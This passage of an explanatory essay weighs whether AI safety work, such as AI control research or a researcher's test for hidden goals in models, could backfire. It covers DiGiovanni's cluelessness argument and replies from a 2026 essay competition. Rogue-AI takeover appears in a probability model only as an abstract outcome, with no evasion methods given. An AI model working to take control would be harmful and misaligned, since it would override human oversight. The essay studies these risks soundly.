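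| Malevolent people | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything else | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.0016 | −0.00032 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.00100 | 0 | −0.00028 |

The research achieves its aim in both cases, but the totals are +0.0010 and about −0.0003. For example, companies might keep control of their AI systems but race so hard that they provoke a war between great powers.

This loss requires quite specific assumptions. With these values, the research does good if more than 37.5 per cent of the probability it takes from rogue AI goes to benevolent people, but in the harmful case only 20 per cent does. "Anything else" also has to be worse than a takeover. Even with the same 20 per cent, the research would do good if "anything else" were worth more than −0.025 instead of −0.2.

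### What the model proves

The changes in probability are very large for a single project. Half a percentage point is 5,000 microdooms, while the estimates of what one career achieves ran from about 0.1 to 286 microdooms. As with k, the argument depends only on relative sizes, so dividing every change by 10,000 would leave every plus and minus sign the same.

DiGiovanni says he pulled the exact numbers "out of thin air" and that this is the point. He thinks nobody has grounds for anything more precise than his ranges, so he sees no point in calling them arbitrary and then making an even more arbitrary guess. He describes the model as merely "the least bad formalization" of a vague state of belief.

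If the set contains functions like these, maximality doesn't rank control research above doing nothing, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether the set should contain them. Someone could equally invent a set in which benevolent people always receive at least 40 per cent of the probability taken from rogue AI. With the values in the second table, control research would then always do good. The verdict therefore depends on which functions the set includes, and nobody has a good method for deciding that.

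DiGiovanni thinks options should remain unranked unless someone can justify narrower ranges of probabilities. Mogensen also puts the burden of proof on people who deny that the range is so wide. Greaves and MacAskill argue the other way, starting from a probability function they consider reasonable. With either starting point, we still need evidence about the particular project.

The model also makes a harmful result easier to reach by treating the values of the four futures as independent. If AI would rule badly for reasons that would also make people rule badly, some combinations of values are unreasonable even though each value is reasonable alone. Changes in probability can also depend on one another. In the earlier example with k no higher than 0.6, a harm of 3 microdooms occurred only with a benefit of 5. Someone who combined that harm with a benefit of 1 would wrongly conclude that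 the project might do harm.

### Does the evidence justify ranges that cross zero?

For some safety work it does. In the earlier RLHF example, the method averted 300 microdooms by the intended route. If it brought powerful AI forward by three days and each lost month added 100 microdooms, k would be about 0.03. If it caused a third of a three-month acceleration and each lost month added 1,000, k would be about 3.3. The 300 is invented, but people who examined this history in detail disagree enough about the other figures that k could fall on either side of 1. The range for founding an AI company on safety grounds is at least as wide, because a new company can speed up AI far more than one method does.

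The range for the researcher's test is more likely to stay above zero. In the earlier head-count, k was only 0.005 for an ordinary safety researcher who sped up AI a tenth as much as a capabilities worker. She could also check whether her test helps engineers make models more capable. If it doesn't, it becomes hard to defend probability functions on which faster capabilities cancel her benefit.

The effects of reactions to the test are harder to bound. Wei Dai's argument about early release depends on how often companies hold a model back until someone solves a known problem, and the published evidence gives no reliable figure for that. The evidence shows that such reactions could do harm but gives little reason to think the harm would exceed the benefit. A careful person could include a probability function on which the expected harm exceeds the benefit, or leave it out, without ignoring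 any evidence.

A range that crosses zero is easier to defend if she counts everything that happens over billions of years, because she then needs a view on whether people would use the future better than AI would. She can learn almost nothing about that from experiments on safety methods. Karnofsky's near-even odds covered this whole period.

Maximality makes the remaining disagreement unusually hard to resolve. A person with a single probability function can respond to reassuring evidence by lowering their probability of backfire, which raises the expected value of the work. Under maximality, a function that gives the work negative expected value counts fully as long as it stays in the set, however many favourable functions there are. To show that the test is better than nothing, the researcher would need evidence strong enough to rule out every function with k at or above 1 as unreasonable.

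## Replies to the case for suspending judgment

If the alignment researcher follows maximality and can't rule out that her side effects exceed her direct effect, she has no impartial reason to prefer joining the project to declining. DiGiovanni thinks the same is true of every choice anyone makes for the sake of the whole future. Some critics answer that people should use a single probability, while others keep a range of probabilities but choose by a different rule. Most of these replies would help the researcher decide, but not always in favour of safety work.

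### A best guess that could easily change

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, recommends using a single probability. He thinks people can study a very hard question and settle on a best guess while admitting they are deeply unsure. In his view, Greaves's two kinds of cluelessness differ in how easily more thought would change that guess. Nobody could work out which small movements of the body prevent hurricanes, so more thought won't change the guess that they make no difference on average. A guess about whether economic growth in poor countries improves the distant future is fragile. Lewis expects that even an hour's thought would change his, though most of his uncertainty would remain.

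He therefore advises people to act on their best guess when they have to choose at once, and otherwise to work on the fragile guesses that matter most. Suppose the researcher's test averts 1 microdoom by the intended route, and her best guess is that side effects cancel 0.8 of it. Joining is then worth 0.2 microdooms. If she first studied the side effects for a month, she might be equally likely to conclude that they cancel 0.3 or 1.3. She would join only in the first case, for an average gain of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The month of study therefore adds 0.15 microdooms to the 0.2 she would expect from joining at once.

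Lewis also thinks ranges lead to too much scepticism, because one probability function that ranks the options differently can prevent a comparison and because ranges can be impossible to narrow. If someone starts with a set of functions covering every possible opinion about a coin's bias, then even after a thousand heads in a row, some function in the set still gives tails a high probability on the next toss.

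Lewis's evidence that guessing beats suspending judgment comes from political forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10 per cent probability that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. He knew almost nothing about politics in most of the 27 countries, but he was right to think it unlikely. Over all his questions, his average Brier score, which measures squared error, was about 0.23, and the median forecaster's was about 0.32. These scores seem to add the errors on both answers, since his 10 per cent forecast scored 0.02 instead of 0.01. On that scale, always saying 50 per cent would score 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, rather than 0.25 as one reader objected.

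Lewis thinks guesses about the next billion years differ only in degree from political forecasts, which also depend on long chains of uncertain inference, even though nobody will ever score those guesses. The comparison is fairly good for a forecast of whether companies will adopt the researcher's test, but much weaker for an estimate of how far each lost month raises p, the probability of an AI catastrophe. A best guess does give her a verdict, but if she thinks the side effects are 1.2 times as large as the benefit, that verdict is to decline.

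The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people must have sharp probabilities rather than ranges. He described two bets that together guarantee a profit of $5, yet someone with a range of probabilities may refuse both. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend one rule for choosing with a range, Γ-maxmin, against his objection. A person who follows that rule and looks ahead will take both bets. She can see that if she takes the first, she will also take the second and be sure of $5, because refusing it would leave her with an expected value as low as −$5. If she refuses the first, she will refuse the second as well and get nothing. Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't establish which sharp probabilities the researcher should use.

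### Deferring to a better-informed self

Another argument against suspended judgment starts from the idea that people should defer to what they would prefer if they knew more. The philosopher Caspar Hare described the difficulty in "Take the Sugar" (2010). In a version for the researcher, she has no preference between an alignment job and a campaigning job, and an extra $100 wouldn't give her one. Someone tosses a coin to decide which contract goes in which of two envelopes, then adds $100 to the left envelope.

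Suppose someone cannot rank two jobs precisely, and adding $100 to either would not make her prefer it. Two envelopes hold one job each, assigned at random, and the left one also holds $100. She should apparently take the left envelope, but she knows that if she looked inside both, she would have no preference. So she must either turn down a free $100 or prefer an envelope that she knows she would not prefer if she looked. Someone who could rank the two jobs precisely would never have this problem. Christian Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears later derived a related contradiction from weaker principles about risky options.

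DiGiovanni replies that these arguments don't show which action has better consequences. This is a good reply, because even if the researcher has a reason to want a complete ranking of her options, that isn't a reason to put safety work at the top.

An entrant in a 2026 essay competition on cluelessness proposed a more useful kind of deference. If a well-informed person has studied evidence that the researcher can't see and concludes that joining is better, that conclusion is evidence, as a doctor's advice is evidence about a treatment. METR's evaluators at Anthropic, for example, might learn whether safety tests lead to earlier releases. But nobody has shown that any expert knows much about the total effect of safety work over billions of years.

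The entrant also argued that gathering information before choosing is better than choosing now, because a better-informed person can still pick the original option. This holds only if the options stay open and gathering the information has no large side effects. The researcher's job offer might expire, and a month spent studying a model might reveal how to make it more capable. DiGiovanni accepts that people with far more evidence could compare some actions, but thinks that much evidence would be very hard to get.

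### Thornley's coin

The competition began in June 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered $7,000 in ordinary prizes and up to $50,000 for an "outlier" (an original solution to cluelessness or a critique decisive enough to move the debate). EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists selected entries, which readers discussed from 17 to 23 August. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) counted 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni himself and Jesse Clifton, who has written about cluelessness with DiGiovanni.

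Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, won first prize. He imagines a claim so obscure that its probability could be anything from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. One option saves 100 people if the claim is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one person for certain. Maximality ranks none of them above another, since the safe option beats each gamble under some probability function. Thornley thinks choosing the safe option would still be wrong, because under every function at least one gamble is much better.

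Tossing a coin to choose between the gambles shows this without relying on intuition. If someone takes the first gamble on heads and the second on tails, the expected number of lives saved is 50 under every probability function, which is better than saving one. Thornley uses the general result that, under standard assumptions, if an option isn't best under any function in the set, some random mixture of the other options is better under all of them. DiGiovanni's conclusion that no action is ever preferable to another would then be false even by maximality.

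The earlier example of the researcher with two probability functions works the same way. Joining was worth +3 on one function and −2 on the other, campaigning was worth −2 and +3, and staying in her present job was worth zero on both. Tossing a coin to choose between joining and campaigning has an expected value of 0.5 on both functions, so it is better than staying.

Thornley proposes avoiding options that aren't best under any function and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one, rather than tossing a coin. He thinks people can find such an option by using the probabilities they would state if forced to name a number. He also recommends comparing it with small variations. For instance, he doubts that any amount of reflection would make a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish look better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that this test proves less than Thornley needs, because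 if the three donations are equally good, $5 isn't uniquely best, but neither of the others is better.

Clifton liked the argument but had three doubts:

- He thinks being best under one function is very weak support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function and terrible under another that favours leaving to push for a pause.
- He isn't sure that people can tell which options are best under some function, given how many courses of action they have.
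- He dislikes preferring a coin toss to an option that is no worse than either result of the toss, because the preference disappears as soon as the coin lands. Thornley replied that his rule never tells anyone to choose a coin toss.

The argument counts against avoiding AI altogether because one can't tell what would help, but it permits campaigning against safety teams as well as joining one. It also works only if staying put isn't best on any function. If the researcher adds a third function on which joining and campaigning are both worth −1, staying put becomes best on that function, and Thornley's rule permits it.

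### Degrees of justification

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects to the sudden jumps that maximality makes. Suppose a project's expected value could be anything from just below zero to a million. Maximality doesn't rank it above doing nothing, but a trivial piece of evidence that moved the lower end just above zero would make the project strictly better. Vinding thinks justification should come in degrees instead. One of his formulas for comparing a project with doing nothing, when its range of expected values crosses zero, is

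(lowest + highest) ÷ (highest − lowest).

The score runs from −1, where doing nothing is fully justified, to +1, where doing the project is fully justified. The researcher's earlier range of −9 to +15 microdooms gives a score of 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25. Making the test twice as effective raises the score to 0.43, although under maximality that improvement made no difference to her choice.

To compare two projects that both have ranges, Vinding considers using the midpoint of each range, but Clifton objects that adding the same background events to both projects can then reverse their order. Vinding gives an example with four probability functions:

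| | Value on each function | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---:|
| Project A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Project B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| Background events | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| A plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

Project A ranks ahead of project B at first, but B ranks ahead once the calculation includes the background events, which neither project affects. Vinding replies that the background can legitimately matter when people compare total prospects, and that other graded rules may avoid the problem. The reversal is still a serious weakness, because the order of two safety projects could depend on how much of the outside world the calculation includes.

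DiGiovanni objects that the ends of the range are too vague. He sees no reason to think that the best case for an action is further from zero than the worst case. For instance, the six examples in his own model of AI control had totals from −0.0122 to +0.0058, which gives a score of −0.36 and counts against control research. But he invented the numbers behind those totals, and other numbers would give a positive score.

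Vinding thinks people have enough evidence to favour doing research that improves their estimates and building up money and skilled people they can use flexibly later. DiGiovanni doubts that this avoids the problem, since building up resources also has large side effects, and the founding of OpenAI supports his doubt.

### Setting aside effects that nobody can weigh

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), the other essay in joint second place, defends a rule that leaves some people out of the calculation. Bracketing means setting aside the consequences that nobody can weigh and deciding based on the rest. Clifton, DiGiovanni and two colleagues proposed two versions of it in 2025. The bottom-up version considers each person separately, drops those for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. The top-down version identifies the largest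 groups of people for whom the combined effect is clear.

The top-down and bottom-up versions of bracketing can disagree. Suppose Ann is certain to lose 1 unit from a policy. Under one probability function, Ben gains 10 and Cara loses 5, and under another, Ben loses 5 and Cara gains 10. The total gain is 4 under either function, so the top-down version favours the policy. The bottom-up version rejects it because only the effect on Ann is clear. *Impartial Partially* supports that result on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individuals. But it means bottom-up bracketing can recommend the option with the lower total under every function.

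Bracketing may favour near-term causes because their main beneficiaries are easier to keep in the calculation. A child who would otherwise die of malaria clearly gains from a bednet. The net's effects on people a thousand years from now are unclear, so bracketing leaves those people out. On the longtermist view, most of the value of AI safety comes from its effects on those distant people. If the side effects of the researcher's test might raise p by more than the test lowers it, it is unclear whether even people alive today gain, so they are left out too and bracketing gives no reason to join.

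Bracketing doesn't always exclude safety work. If the researcher had good evidence that the test lowers p over the next few decades, everyone alive today would clearly gain. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for present people, bracketing would then favour AI safety over bednets if the risk of catastrophe were 5 per cent, but not if it were 0.1 per cent.

Mogensen wasn't entirely convinced by the essay, because the result seems to depend on how to identify the same person in two different futures. DiGiovanni said it made him more favourable to bottom-up bracketing, but he doubts that its best versions will help people choose. Bednets seem to help some people in the far future and harm others, and he has no idea which effects are larger. If those people stay in the calculation, even the case for bednets becomes unclear.

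### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

According to *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West 2026), the problem is that people haven't worked out everything that follows from what they already know. Someone may know that people who give up beef often eat more chicken, and that chickens suffer more per calorie, without realising that a campaign against beef could therefore increase suffering. On this view, a new argument gives people the result of a calculation they hadn't yet done.

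Let v be the researcher's current estimate of how much better joining is than declining. West assumes she can't predict which way further thought will move the estimate, since otherwise she should move it now. If R is the expected squared distance between v and the estimate she would eventually reach, the probability that unlimited thought would reverse her preference is at most

1 ÷ (1 + v²/R).

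If v is 0.5 microdooms and she expects it to move by about 0.25, R is 0.0625 and the probability is at most 20 per cent. If she expects it to move by about 1, the limit is 80 per cent, which is too high to help her much. West suggests estimating R from how much the estimate has moved so far. This works best if people tend to think first of the considerations that matter most on their own view of the world. For example, a person choosing between two AI safety projects considers how useful the results would be long before considering which project a friend would find cooler.

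Stockfish, a leading chess program, similarly searches for longer when its top-ranked move keeps changing and stops when the choice has settled. A reader replied that modern engines have learned from huge numbers of games, so new positions resemble old ones, while the future may not resemble the past. West answered that the formula holds regardless, but agreed that estimates of R deserve some scepticism.

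The formula also requires values for v and R, and DiGiovanni's objection to precise estimates applies to both. The formula limits only the chance that the researcher will change her mind by thinking more about what she already knows. West accepts this and says a person's final best guess could be quite bad. His model could therefore support a positive verdict on a safety project that people have studied for a long time, provided the facts they started with were sound.

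### A simulation of clueless agents

Whether best guesses lead to better decisions depends partly on what people can learn by acting. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tests this with simulations. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 designed and ran the simulations and wrote the essay. The forum user dan.pandori chose the line of argument, read the code and reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, an agent chooses 500 times between ten projects and a safe option worth zero. The projects' true values are random, so about half do harm. Each time the agent tries a project, it gets a rough estimate of that project's value.

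| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value in 300 runs |
|---|---|---:|
| Single probability function | Acts when a value drawn from its beliefs beats zero | 661 |
| Range, picking freely | Chooses at random among options that maximality permits | 670 |
| Range, staying safe | Acts only if a project's lowest expected value is above zero | 0 |

The difference between the first two agents is no larger than chance would produce. The free picker begins with eleven permitted options and ends with one, because trying projects narrows its ranges. The safe agent never acts in any run, so it learns nothing.

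The second simulation removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values, and nothing indicates which is better. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess averaged about zero, as did tossing a coin.

In the third, an agent can stay in a familiar field and earn 1 unit at each step, or enter an unfamiliar one. If the new field is favourable, the agent earns 2 units per step. If not, it loses 50 units once and returns to the familiar field. With *T* total steps, entering is better on average when the probability that the new field is favourable exceeds 51/(*T* + 51). This threshold is 0.34 for 100 steps and 0.09 for 500. Suppose the agent's probabilities that the field is favourable range from 0.15 to 0.9. With 500 steps, entering is better under every probability function, so the agent should enter. With 250 steps, the threshold is 0.17, which lies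 within the agent's range, so maximality permits either choice.

These results depend heavily on the harm being limited. If a bad field destroyed everything the agent would ever earn, entering would be better only when the probability of a good field was above 0.5, however many steps there were, so an agent with the same range could never rank the options. Much of the harm that critics fear from safety work is hard to undo, since nobody can take back a published method or recover lost preparation time.

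DiGiovanni replied that people can discover some new considerations without discovering all those that determine whether an action does good, and that nobody knows how many steps remain. He also said he never told people to do nothing, since other values can still guide them. *A case for ignoring unawareness* starts from the simpler reply that if his argument leaves no reason to choose anything, people may as well assume it is wrong. His answer is again that other values can guide them, so someone who ignored his argument might pass over an option that honesty or compassion favoured.

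For the researcher, the simulations support small trials with quick feedback, such as running her test on a few models and checking whether engineers use the results to improve capabilities. They don't show that such trials lower p, which she can't observe.

### DiGiovanni's clarifications

On 1 September 2026, DiGiovanni published a list of ways entrants had misunderstood him. He asks only that people have grounds, which can be informal, for expecting their idealised selves to reach a particular conclusion. Some entrants had thought he required people to know what that conclusion would be. If someone has exactly as much reason to think an action's value is *x* as to think it is −*x*, for every *x*, they should expect zero.

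He also does not deny that there are impartial reasons for particular actions. The chance that the researcher's test will catch a dangerous model, for example, is a reason to join. But he denies that anyone can show that all the reasons, taken together, favour joining. This weakens replies that only point to a good reason for safety work, including the firefighter comparison.

He also rejects the view that people should suspend judgment just because an unknown objection might exist. He claims that the missing considerations are weighty on both sides, that their balance is ambiguous, and that ignoring them would still leave the descriptions of the known effects vague.

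Jim Buhler sees only a difference of degree between everyday choices and attempts to improve the whole future. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, he arranges choices from clear to doubtful, like stations on a railway line. The first is refusing to press a button that would certainly cause human extinction. Later stations include stopping a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity and persuading the US government to spend more on preventing nuclear proliferation. Building a general AI safety community comes last. A narrow test for hidden goals seems to belong somewhat earlier, because fewer of its effects depend on what other people decide to do. If so, better evidence about the test's side effects could be enough to make a preference for or against it justified rather than arbitrary.

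### The unawarded prize

The judges didn't award the outlier prize, which remains open. Aldred and Tremlett report that they saw some promise in the winning essays but didn't significantly change their minds.

This is some evidence that DiGiovanni's argument has no easy refutation, since dozens of people, including professional philosophers, looked for one. But entrants had only about two months, and the judges weren't neutral. DiGiovanni was judging objections to his own argument, and Mogensen and Clifton had both written papers that take cluelessness very seriously. An essay could expose a real flaw without persuading them. It could also correct part of the argument without being decisive enough for the prize, as Thornley's may have done.

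The decision also provides no evidence about the size of any side effect of AI safety work. The competition was for replies to a general argument about all attempts to do good, so even a winning reply might have shown only that people can compare such attempts, not whether safety work does more good than harm.
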